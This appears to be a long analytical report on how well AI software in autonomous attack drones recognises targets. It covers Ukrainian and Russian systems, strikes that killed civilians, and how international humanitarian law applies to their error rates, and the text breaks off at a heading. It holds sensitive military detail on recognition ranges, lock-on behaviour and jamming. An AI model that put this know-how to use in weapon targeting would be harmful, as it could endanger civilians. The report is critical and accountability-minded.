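ZIR, a Ukrainian module about the size of a bar of soap, is a clearer example of recognition on the drone itself. It has a camera, a small computer and a model trained on publicly available data. CSIS reports that it detects targets automatically and locks on to them from 1 km away, then operates by itself for up to 3 km, even under jamming. It strikes within about 90 cm of the chosen point and can follow vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. These appear to be the maker's figures, and they don't include recall or precision.

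CSIS lists its classes as infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, air defence systems, artillery, armoured vehicles and tanks. The classes for civilian cars and minivans are useful, but all trucks share one class. The only class for people is infantry, so a farmer in view would have to be labelled as infantry or left unmarked.

ZIR's makers want it to search a zone and attack what it finds without a link to an operator. For that use, how often it confuses trucks and people would matter far more than its range.

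Published figures for the range at which drones can recognise targets vary widely. According to CSIS, recognition on board Ukrainian drones used to work at about 300 m, but by 2025 it worked at 1 km on average in combat and 2 km in the best conditions. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that the cameras on first-person-view (FPV) drones could not recognise targets at 500 m. The manufacturer had been testing machine vision for almost two years and called it "raw".

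Claims for specific products mostly fall between these. The Ukrainian company TAF Drones told UNITED24 Media that its module locks on to fixed objects from up to 500 m and moving ones from 150 m. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports that the TFL-1 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law guides a drone over the last 400 to 500 m. Another of the company's modules uses a thermal camera to detect drones in flight from 50 to 1,000 m away, depending on the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones*.

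| Who gives the figure | Distance | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS (2025) | 1 km on average, 2 km at best | Recognises targets |
| CSIS, on ZIR | 1 km | Detects targets and locks on |
| Manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War (2025) | Less than 500 m | Recognises targets |
| TAF Drones | 500 m if fixed, 150 m if moving | Locks on |
| The Fourth Law, TFL-1 | 400 to 500 m | Guides the drone to a chosen target |
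| The Fourth Law, thermal module | 50 m to 1 km | Detects drones in flight |

Differences between cameras could explain much of the disagreement. The wide daylight camera in the earlier example puts fewer than 4 pixels across a 3 m wide vehicle at 500 m, and about 2 at 1 km, well short of the 8 that Johnson's criteria require for recognition. Such a camera would probably cause the problem the manufacturer complained about. Many FPV drones do even worse because their cheap analogue video has poor resolution.

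A 1,280-pixel camera would need a lens with a field of view of about 27 degrees to put 8 pixels across the same vehicle at 1 km. Such lenses are ordinary, so a range of 1 km is believable for vehicles in good light. But the picture would be only 480 m wide at that distance, and a person half a metre across would span little more than one pixel. CSIS doesn't say which cameras, targets or success rates its average is based on, so it is safest to read 1 km as a distance at which some drones can pick out vehicles.

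Recent reports don't establish how reliable recognition is. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda quoted an operator who was delighted that the AI detects a target from a kilometre away and draws a box around it when the operator may not see it at all. This supports detection at that distance, but doesn't show how often the box surrounds a real target. The thermal module's maker gives it a "detection accuracy" of 80%, again without saying whether the other 20% are misses or false alarms. The twentyfold variation in the module's range is more informative because it shows how misleading a single figure for good weather could be.

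### Why drones that hit more often may not recognise targets better

CSIS also reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS uses the term for lock-on software that takes over after the operator has confirmed a target, so the figures don't measure how well the drone recognises targets or whether the operator confirmed the right object.

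This software mostly prevents failures in flying the drone. A drone that has already locked on avoids three problems. Russian units surround valuable equipment with jammers that cut the radio link within 200 to 300 m, just as the drone makes its final approach. Hills and buildings block the signal when the drone descends. The video can also reach the pilot two or three seconds late, and in that time a lorry travelling at 50 km/h moves 28 to 42 m.

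Better guidance makes a drone more likely to reach the object its pilot locked on to, even if that object is the wrong one. Suppose pilots make 1,000 flights and lock on to the wrong object in 50 of them. If the share of drones that arrive rises from 20% to 80%, total strikes rise from 200 to 800, and strikes on wrong objects rise from 10 to 40. Wrong objects still account for 5% of strikes, but there are four times as many of those strikes unless the army flies less. It might, since CSIS says that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

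The percentages are rough. CSIS puts the improvement at three to four times, but a rise from 10–20% to 70–80% could be anything from 3.5 to 8 times. The starting rate also depends on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots manage 30 to 50%, so the software might less than double a skilled pilot's success rate. A hit means only that the drone landed within a "reasonable" radius, close enough to strike a tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

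Makers' figures have the same limits. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, says in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* that one brigade's hit rate rose from 20% to 80% with its products. The company's Maksym Savanevskyi claims a two- to fourfold improvement in Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. Smith (2026), in *Ukrainian Armor and The Fourth Law collaborate on a new EW-resistant drone*, reports the same improvement for a drone with the company's module, which the makers attribute to resistance to jamming. RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten launches with TFL-1 all hit their targets, but with so few launches the true hit rate could still be as low as 74%.

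Recognition does play a small part in some of these systems. Azhnyuk says the newer software recognises a vehicle as it passes through shadow or behind trees, where older trackers followed a patch of pixels and lost it. The Lancet that swerved into a pile of debris shows why this is useful. But the software only re-identifies the object the pilot chose, and doesn't check whether that choice was right.

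Independent accounts are also less favourable about moving targets. Makers say that their modules can follow vehicles at 60 to 80 km/h, but Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* (September 2025) reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not reliably hit moving targets. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War had described the same problem four months earlier. A module could reach its stated top speed in a good demonstration and still fail often in combat.

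### Two American results, traced to their sources

News articles often cite two American figures as evidence about AI weapons. Neither comes from a small drone choosing its own targets.

Project Maven is a US military programme that began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One, Maven's first software was identifying people, vehicles and types of building in video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones with about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. Air Force Times, citing a 2024 Bloomberg report that used Pentagon data, says Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

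The pictures and the task probably differed, so the fall from 80% to 60% doesn't mean that the software got worse. The comparison with analysts is more useful, since few other military figures compare people with software. But Air Force Times doesn't give the analysts' score in bad weather, so it's unclear whether the gap widened or the analysts did badly too. The accuracy figures also don't separate missed objects from wrong labels. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the later Maven Smart System as a tool that uses many kinds of sensor to help soldiers choose targets and sends each request up the chain of command, whereas a cheap drone working on its own has one or two cameras and can't refer its choice to a person.

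More recent reporting on Maven has mainly covered how it is used. Lawfare describes its reported role in American military operations in the first half of 2026. Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 percentages in March 2026, but the software may have changed in those two years, so the percentages are best treated as historical.

In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to find a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. Testers then used it to look for several missiles in data from another sensor, which was almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence in its answers was 90%.

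Later accounts have made this result less clear. The 90% was the program's own confidence, although the headline might suggest it was an accuracy measured before the test. Air Force Times reports that the program scored 25% in "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test with a different sensor and viewing angle. Simpson did not say how many pictures were used, and he blamed the training data.

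Even so, the result shows strikingly bad calibration. In Shaya's later radar experiment, accuracy collapsed when a network was shown vehicles from an unfamiliar height, which suggests that the change of angle alone could have caused much of the failure. Today's detectors are better, but an army that trains them on drone video shot at an angle and then uses them from directly overhead would be taking the same risk.

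### What operators say about errors and friendly fire

Operators mostly complain that the drones miss or lose targets, often because of the weather or the light. In a test the Kyiv Independent attended in western Ukraine, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it found the right car. Meduza reports that Russia's Yolka interceptor drone works less well when its crew launches it towards the sun.

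Published accounts discuss false alarms mainly as a fear. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians, and even Russians, distrust autonomous weapons because a false alarm could mean an attack on their own side, but they gave no count of such attacks. The fear is reasonable because both armies use Soviet-designed tanks such as the T-72, so correctly detecting a tank does not establish whose it is. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on video from cheap cameras can tell a tank from a person, but that telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved".

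Armies therefore rely on other information to protect their own troops. Ukrainian drone crews use an application called Mission Control to plan flights and avoid friendly fire, according to the Institute for the Study of War. An autonomous drone could carry a map of friendly positions, but once jamming cut its link, it would not receive updates when units moved.

The developers' choices suggest that they don't fully trust the software. Aero Center and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times leave the final decision to an operator, and Matviyuk says this is to keep civilians from being hit. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine has no plans to let its long-range drones select their own targets, because those drones spend so long over Russian cities. Both choices are a military disadvantage, since they tie up scarce pilots and need a working link at least until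 lock-on. Law and politics also favour keeping a person involved, so distrust is probably only part of the reason.

### Why wrong strikes go uncounted

CSIS gives one false-alarm rate, 1.6%, for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles, but none for any camera system. It is hard to tell when an exploding drone has hit the wrong target. If jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the pilot never sees the last seconds, and the explosion destroys whatever the drone recorded. A second drone may film the result, but smoke or distance can make a burnt farm lorry look much like a military one.

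The people who could count wrong strikes also have little reason to do so. Meduza reports that drone units on both sides respond well to performance targets based on the number and type of objects destroyed. Such a system rewards a crew for reporting a doubtful hit as a tank, but not for reporting that it hit a civilian van. Makers need orders, and Bondar suspects that marketing drives much of the talk of AI in Ukrainian drones. Ministries want to reassure allies and frighten the enemy. This doesn't prove that the published figures are false, but most errors in them probably overstate how well the software works. Admissions of failure from people who build or fly these drones therefore carry more weight than their number alone would justify.

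Measuring the rate of wrong strikes would require a random sample of flights, including unfilmed ones, and an independent investigator to establish what each drone had selected and what it struck. More reports of hits would not be enough. So far, investigators have looked closely only at single strikes that drew attention for some other reason.

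## Individual autonomous strikes examined afterwards

Examining a single strike can show what the software was searching for and where the attack went wrong. But few strikes by drones that may have chosen their own targets have left public evidence, and the last seconds of even the best documented one remain unexplained.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The fullest account is a New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), which draws on Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this and other attacks in the city.

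The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station. Once close, it was meant to pick its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its software had been trained to recognise. It hit a wall before it got there. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, it failed to get round a building near the station.

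Ukrainian officials first suspected that the drones had no pilot because they carried cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. A pilot can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, but the published accounts mention no cable in the wreckage. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones, from the same family of boards that researchers use to measure how fast compact detectors run. Nvidia confirmed the identification from the newspaper's photographs.

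The hardware doesn't prove that a drone selected its own target. The same computer could compare the ground below with stored pictures and guide the drone to a fixed point. Ukrainian intelligence has also reported finding a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile. The software is better evidence. Officials say the module was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read code showing which kinds of object it would recognise and attack. But the news reports only describe this code, and the officials belong to one side in the war.

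It is also unclear which drone the evidence came from. Kramer writes that officials examined the chip from the fatal attack, but the reporters saw the remains of two drones that had failed to explode. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's findings, notes that the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. The Insider says the computers came from other drones. If so, investigators matched the fatal drone to the others by its type, its missing antennas and its radio silence. That match makes it likely, but not certain, that the fatal drone carried the same software.

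Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, which is a weaker claim than saying the software chose the target in this strike.

The crash shows very little about how well the drone recognised objects. The drone may not have found a tank yet, may have found one and flown straight towards it with a building in the way, or may have mistaken something on the wall for a tank. The published accounts describe a failure to steer, but don't explain how investigators ruled out a mistaken target. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality. If they used no real pictures, a mistaken target is more plausible, since detectors trained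 only on synthetic images did much worse on real ones in the TNO and thermal experiments.

Accurate recognition would not have made the strike lawful. A propane tank at a petrol station is normally a civilian object, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Russian army had a military reason to attack this one. Local air defence officials say that Russia has tested autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia against pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as against military recruitment centres, but nobody has explained why. If the drone had flown round the building and hit a tank, the hit would have counted as a correct detection on a benchmark, and the fire might have killed more people. On this account, the main fault lay with the people who chose the station and the type of object to attack before launch.

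### Near Chasiv Yar, around 2024

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist about an earlier test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates it to around the middle of 2024. Kokhanovskyy said that ten quadcopters flew by themselves to a chosen section of the front, 3 to 5 km away, then began searching for targets and attacking them. They had no link to an operator, so nobody could watch the video or call them back. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

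The only source for this account is Kokhanovskyy, who was not present at the test. Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that an unnamed military unit ran it. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Ukraine officially bans fully autonomous attacks on people. Other officials at the event where Kokhanovskyy spoke said that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. A drone maker could benefit from looser rules, so it has a reason to present the technology as proven.

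Even if every detail is true, the test gives no rate of wrong strikes, because testers can't count a strike as wrong without a rule that separates targets from everything else. The drones were meant to attack anything they detected in the area, so hitting a medic or a farmer would have counted as a success, just as hitting a rifleman would. The test didn't require the software to tell these people apart, so the result can't show whether it could.

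The numbers are also incomplete. If each known target took one drone, the known targets account for about three of the ten drones. The others may have crashed, found nothing, hit the same targets again or hit something that the later flight missed. We can't calculate recall without knowing how many people and vehicles were in the area. Even if all three known strikes hit lawful targets, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate of correct strikes as low as 37%.

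The law professor Hitoshi Nasu argues in *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (Lieber Institute, 2021) that armies could avoid almost all of the difficulty of telling civilians from fighters by using autonomous attack drones only where they expect no civilians. The heavily contested front near Chasiv Yar might have met that condition, but there is no published record of anyone checking. The restriction also does not protect soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. A drone sent afterwards can film a body in uniform, but it cannot show what the soldier was doing when the first drone arrived.

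Kokhanovskyy says the method never came into wider use. One academic told New Scientist that the test must therefore have shown that drones work better with people in control, but Ukraine's ban could explain the decision not to expand its use just as well.

### The Lancet-3 that struck debris

The Russian Lancet-3 that swerved away from an armoured vehicle and hit a pile of debris was using lock-on, so it had not selected the vehicle by itself. The case is still useful because public footage shows the failure. The Institute for the Study of War describes the incident as one of several reported glitches in the drone's automatic lock-on in late 2023 and early 2024.

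The most likely explanation is that the tracker jumped from one object to another. A simple tracker searches each new frame for the patch that best matches the object it was following. As the drone dives, the vehicle quickly gets larger in the picture and its outline changes, so nearby debris of similar shape and shade can become the better match. Nobody has published the tracker's internal scores for this flight, so this explanation remains a guess.

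Videos of Lancet operators' screens from that period often showed a box that moved with the target and the words "target locked". Breaking Defense points out that a viewer can't tell whether the software was guiding the drone or only highlighting the target for its operator. The journalist David Hambling noticed that the box and the words had disappeared from later videos, and concluded that the makers had released the software too early and withdrawn it, though they could have removed the display and kept the software.

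Later Lancet videos showed the names of vehicle types instead of the general "target locked" notice, according to SOFX's *Advancements in Autonomous Warfare Show Russian Kamikaze Drone Targeting with AI*. Investigators could compare a name with the object in the picture to see whether it was correct, which they couldn't do with the general notice. But a name on the screen wouldn't show that the software used it to choose or follow the target.

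TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv* reports that debris from a Lancet, reportedly with AI guidance, has since fallen in central Kyiv, far from the front. The retired major Oleksii Hetman said that such drones search for targets using stored images and need no outside signal. The location of the debris doesn't show which image the drone was trying to match, or whether it had found a match.

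### Libya, 2020

A few sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) set off a debate about whether an autonomous drone had already killed someone. In March 2020 Libya's internationally recognised government, with Turkish support, began an offensive against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had attacked supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. The panel added that operators had programmed these systems to attack without a data link.

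The passage gives no date, place or number of casualties for any attack by a Kargu-2. Because of the word "or", it doesn't establish that a Kargu-2, rather than a larger drone, hit any particular convoy. The annex on the weapon is a one-page infographic. As Nasu points out, the panel did not say for certain that drones operating without supervision had killed anyone.

The source of the claim is also unclear. Aviation Week's *UN* traces it to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source comes after a later sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones. Another footnote, which covers the whole subsection, lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two publications by outside analysts, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Readers can't tell which of these supports the statement about autonomy. Pandemic restrictions also limited the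 panel's travel, and its members reached Libya only in late November, months after Haftar's troops had left the Tripoli area.

Fragments of a Kargu-2 could have proved that one exploded, but not who or what chose its target, because an operator can also fly the drone by hand, as ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes. A Libyan technical committee used fragments to identify a weapon after a drone strike killed about 30 students at Tripoli's military academy in January 2020. It found that the weapon was a Chinese-made Blue Arrow 7 missile.

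The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's website, however, described an autonomous mode that used AI to identify targets. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, doubts both kinds of statement because companies exaggerate AI in their marketing and users have reasons to deny using it. It suggests the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps tell people from cars. If they only locked on to objects and followed them, they would have been closer to heat-seeking missiles.

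The case therefore doesn't show how often the Kargu-2 recognised anything correctly. The panel called the combination of armed drones and autonomous weapons highly effective against Haftar's air defence vehicles, but that assessment describes a military result. It doesn't separate the Kargu-2's contribution from that of the larger drones or cover what else they hit.

### Records needed to assess recognition

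To find out whether the software recognised its target correctly, investigators would need several records from the same flight.

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Mission settings | The area and classes of object that people allowed the drone to attack |
| Control log | Whether a person or the software selected the target, and when any link failed |
| Stored video | What the camera saw, including people nearby |
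| Boxes and confidence scores | What the software took each object for, and what it ignored |
| Copy of the model, with its version and threshold | Whether the same pictures produce the same result again |

They would also have to establish on the ground what was there. In Zaporizhzhia, a box around part of the wall would show that the software had made a mistake, while a box around a propane tank would suggest that recognition had worked and steering had failed. Video without the boxes could leave both explanations open.

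The model could be the most useful record because it would let investigators measure an error rate. If the unencrypted computers in Zaporizhzhia held a complete copy, Ukrainian engineers could run it on thousands of pictures of streets and petrol stations. They could count how many propane tanks it detected and how often it marked a boiler or water tank instead. Nobody appears to have published such a test. It would measure the software's general accuracy but would not explain what happened on 6 July.

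The software version matters because an army can change it without changing the drone. Two drones with the same camera and computer may differ completely in what they attack, and a model recovered in July may be out of date by August. UNIDIR similarly warns that examining a weapon's internal parts won't always show what it can do.

An expendable drone seldom leaves these records because they are on board when it explodes. A drone can carry enough storage for them. One Russian drone that reportedly selects its own targets has a drive of more than 100 gigabytes, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That could hold about 44 hours of video at 5 megabits a second, far more than one flight would produce. But the drone also carries a 3 kg warhead, and there is no report of what the drive stores.

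A piloted drone normally sends its video to the operator, so a copy can survive, but a drone with no link sends nothing. According to Small Wars Journal, attacks by such drones may leave neither operator logs nor video, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny. A drone could transmit a few pictures just before impact, but jamming might block them, and transmitting would sacrifice some of the protection that radio silence gives.

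Any evidence that survives a strike is usually split between the two sides. The army that launched the drone has the mission settings and a copy of the model, but the wreckage lands in enemy territory. The enemy may find the stored video but may be unable to read it if it is encrypted.

Drones that land intact are easier to study but may not be typical, because a drone that finds no target and runs out of power is more likely to survive than one that dives and explodes. Records from recovered drones could therefore contain too many missed targets and too few detections that led to attacks, including attacks on the wrong thing.

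## What the error rates imply for lawful autonomous attack

Nobody has measured how often a small drone's software leads to a strike on the wrong person or object, and no treaty sets a maximum rate for such errors. A commander who wants to use such a drone therefore has to judge whether an attack would be lawful without either figure. Simple arithmetic can still show what error rate might be tolerable in a given place, and how much testing it would take to prove that a drone meets it.

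### The rules on attacks

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I. The United States hasn't ratified it, but the ICRC treats the main rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states.

| Article | Rule | How recognition errors matter |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | States must determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful | Reviewers need to know how often the software errs, and in what conditions |
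| 48 | Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives | A false alarm can lead to an attack on a civilian object |
| 51(4) | Attacks must not be indiscriminate | Someone has to be able to direct the weapon at a specific military objective |
| 51(5) | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | Bystanders the software misses add to the harm |
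| 52 | A target must contribute to military action, and attacking it must offer a definite advantage. In doubt, attackers must presume that an object normally used by civilians is civilian | A correct label doesn't make the object a lawful target |
| 57 | Attackers must do everything feasible to verify targets, and must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful | A drone with no link can't receive an order to stop |

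None of these articles sets a permitted error rate. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that no formula can fully capture who is a combatant or what is a military objective. For example, software could have recognised one of the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia perfectly and still attacked a civilian object.

Lawyers generally judge commanders on what they knew or should have known at the time, so a reasonable mistake about a single vehicle isn't automatically a violation. This standard is harder to apply to software. A commander who knows a drone's false-alarm rate knows before launch that it will misidentify some civilian vehicles as targets, but not which ones.

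In the ICRC's view, an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because no human decision follows. Before launch, the commander must therefore make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole flight. The ICRC considers an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if the commander activates the weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or without knowing what else could trigger it.

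States and lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack, which affects whether a commander may weigh civilian harm against military advantage across many strikes together. The ICRC accepts that strikes on several radars can count together if they all serve to break one air-defence system. If the strikes are unrelated, the commander must weigh the expected civilian harm of each against the advantage of that strike alone. Strikes by drones sent to attack any military lorry would usually be unrelated, so a good average over a hundred flights wouldn't justify a flight over a busy road.

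### Rare targets in civilian traffic

Suppose a drone searches an area with 10 military vehicles and 190 civilian ones. Its software has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% per civilian vehicle, so on average it designates 9 military vehicles and 9.5 civilian ones as targets. More than half of its designations are wrong, although it classifies about 95% of all the vehicles correctly.

With M military and C civilian vehicles, the share of designations that are wrong is

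(false-alarm rate × C) ÷ (recall × M + false-alarm rate × C)

The table gives this share for three mixes of traffic and three false-alarm rates, always with a recall of 90%.

| Military share of vehicles | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 51% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 85% | 35% | 5% |

In a test with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, the first detector's precision would be 95%. Where only one vehicle in a hundred is military, it would be 15%. If the intelligence is out of date and the military vehicles have left, the detector will still designate some vehicles, all of them civilian.

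In the ICRC's example, an attack is indiscriminate if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike. With 190 civilian vehicles and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a commander should expect nine or ten wrong designations, so the attack would plainly be indiscriminate by that standard. At a rate of 0.5%, the chance of at least one wrong designation is 61%. At 0.05%, it is 9%, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a commander should "expect" a wrong designation.

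These false-alarm rates are invented, because published tests of drone detectors don't report false alarms per civilian vehicle. Real rates would vary greatly between vehicles. The software might never mistake most family cars for targets, but it might make that mistake every time with a farmer's old army lorry. The calculation also leaves out sheds, wrecks and other clutter, which would add false alarms.

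### Repeated looks

A drone's software examines each vehicle in many frames and can make a mistake in any of them. If errors in different frames were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per frame would give a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm in 10 frames, and 39% in 100 frames, or about four seconds of video at 24 frames a second. If a drone struck after any single detection, its risk of striking in error would rise quickly despite the low error rate per frame.

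But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so their errors aren't independent. If the software misidentified a vehicle in either every frame or none, 100 frames would carry the same 0.5% risk as one. The true figure lies between 0.5% and 39%, and only testing on whole video sequences can show where.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several detections in a row, but it is dangerous to assume that errors in successive frames are independent, too. Suppose the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for targets in 90% of frames because they look so similar, and mistakes the rest in 0.1% of frames. The average false-alarm rate is then about 1% per frame. A developer who assumed independence would calculate that one civilian vehicle in a million triggers three false alarms in a row. The actual rate would be about one in 137, and nearly all of those vehicles would be lookalikes.

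Looking at a target from another side should help more than looking again from the same side, since a tractor that resembles an armoured carrier from behind may not resemble one from the front. But moving to another side takes time and battery power, and it exposes the drone. A second drone running the same recognition model would add little if it approached from the same direction.

### Proving that errors are rare

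Suppose testers show the software n civilian vehicles, chosen at random and independently, and it makes no errors. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p once this chance falls to 5%, which requires about 3/p vehicles.

| Error rate to rule out | Vehicles needed with no errors | Vehicles needed with one error |
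|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.05% | 6,000 | 9,500 |

In the example with 10 military vehicles among 200, the developers would need the result in the last row to keep wrong designations to about 1%. A test on 300 vehicles with no false alarms would still be consistent with a false-alarm rate just under 1%, at which about one designation in six would be wrong.

Each trial has to use a different vehicle. Three thousand frames showing ten cars are closer to ten trials than to 3,000, and ten trials without an error are still consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. Developers also can't keep adjusting the software until it passes the same test, because it may then pass that test but do worse on other vehicles.

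The result holds only for conditions like those tested. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. Repeated tuning could fit it so closely to the European test sites that it performed worse in the tropics, even though its training had covered them. An army that wanted to prove a 0.1% error rate separately for each combination of day or night, clear air or haze, and summer or winter would need eight sets of 3,000 vehicles, or 24,000 in total.

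Testers can run such tests without firing anything, by filming civilian vehicles from above in car parks and on motorways. Cost alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of published false-alarm rates. But the civilian vehicles a drone would meet near a front line, muddy, damaged and loaded with furniture, would be much harder to film.

Frequent updates are a bigger obstacle to legal review. The ICRC says states must review a weapon again when a modification changes its function or effects, including changes from machine learning. Ukrainian developers retrain their models repeatedly, and each new version could make mistakes that the old one didn't. An army could test every version on the same set of videos in a few hours, provided it kept the videos secret from the developers. But Article 36 doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders would have to trust the result.

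Shoker and Dorsey argue that states should have to prove compliance before deployment, instead of leaving others to find evidence of harm afterwards. They write mainly about software that recommends targets to people, but the argument is stronger for a drone that attacks on its own, because the drone often destroys the evidence.

### The case for binding limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only in places without civilians. Armies would also have to limit the area, duration and number of strikes, and be able to step in.

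The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) begins its argument with what a commander can know at launch. A tank will probably still be a military objective when the drone finds it, but a civilian bus that has just carried soldiers may have gone back to carrying civilian passengers. A person's status can change even faster. The paper adds that weapons built to attack people could spread to police forces, criminals and terrorists. It also warns that large numbers of drones unable to recognise people who are wounded or surrendering could leave no survivors, which could break the ban on denying quarter.

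The calculations support limiting targets to tanks and keeping the weapon away from civilians. Limiting targets to tanks should lower the false-alarm rate, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks, and keeping the weapon away from civilians reduces the number of vehicles it could mistake for one. The formula cannot be applied to attacks on people, because there is no measured error rate for them.

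Limiting autonomous attacks to objects that are military by nature works less well for lorries. A purpose-built army lorry may belong in that legal category, so a treaty would have to exclude lorries or rely on software to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, which it can't do reliably.

The ICRC points to landmines as a precedent. States restricted them in 1980 and again in 1996, then most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 because the restrictions had not done enough. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a mine explodes under anyone who steps on it, giving it a false-alarm rate of almost 100%. A drone that wrongly attacked 1% of the civilians it encountered would be far more selective. But a drone can pass hundreds of people in an hour, while a mine affects only people who come to it.

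The ICRC also argues that bans work best before armies start using a weapon, as with blinding lasers in the 1990s. Reports of Russian drones that choose their own targets suggest that this opportunity has partly passed.

### Places and objects where errors are rare

Others think existing law allows autonomous attack where mistakes are very unlikely. Much military practice supports this view. Ships have long carried automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and attack radars by their emissions since the early 1990s, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) recounts. The ICRC itself says that armies mostly use autonomous weapons against such objects, away from civilians and with a person supervising.

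Where a drone is used can matter more than how good its software is. If the area in the example held 2 civilian vehicles instead of 190, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would make an average of 0.1 wrong designations alongside 9 correct ones, so about 1% of its designations would be wrong. Achieving roughly the same result in the original traffic would require a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower. This is the best argument for allowing some autonomous attacks with today's detectors.

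Limiting attacks to empty areas depends on the commander being right about which areas are empty. Suppose nine missions in ten go to areas with 2 civilian vehicles each, but the intelligence for the tenth is wrong and the area has 190. Over the ten missions, about 10% of designations would be wrong, and more than nine tenths of these errors would come from the tenth mission. An army relying on empty areas therefore has to know how often the areas it believes are empty have people in them. No published test of drones measures this error rate.

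Villages near a front are seldom empty for long. Residents return for animals or belongings, and aid workers arrive to evacuate people. Nasu's proposal to keep such drones away from civilians would be easier to follow at sea or against drones in flight.

### The comparison with soldiers

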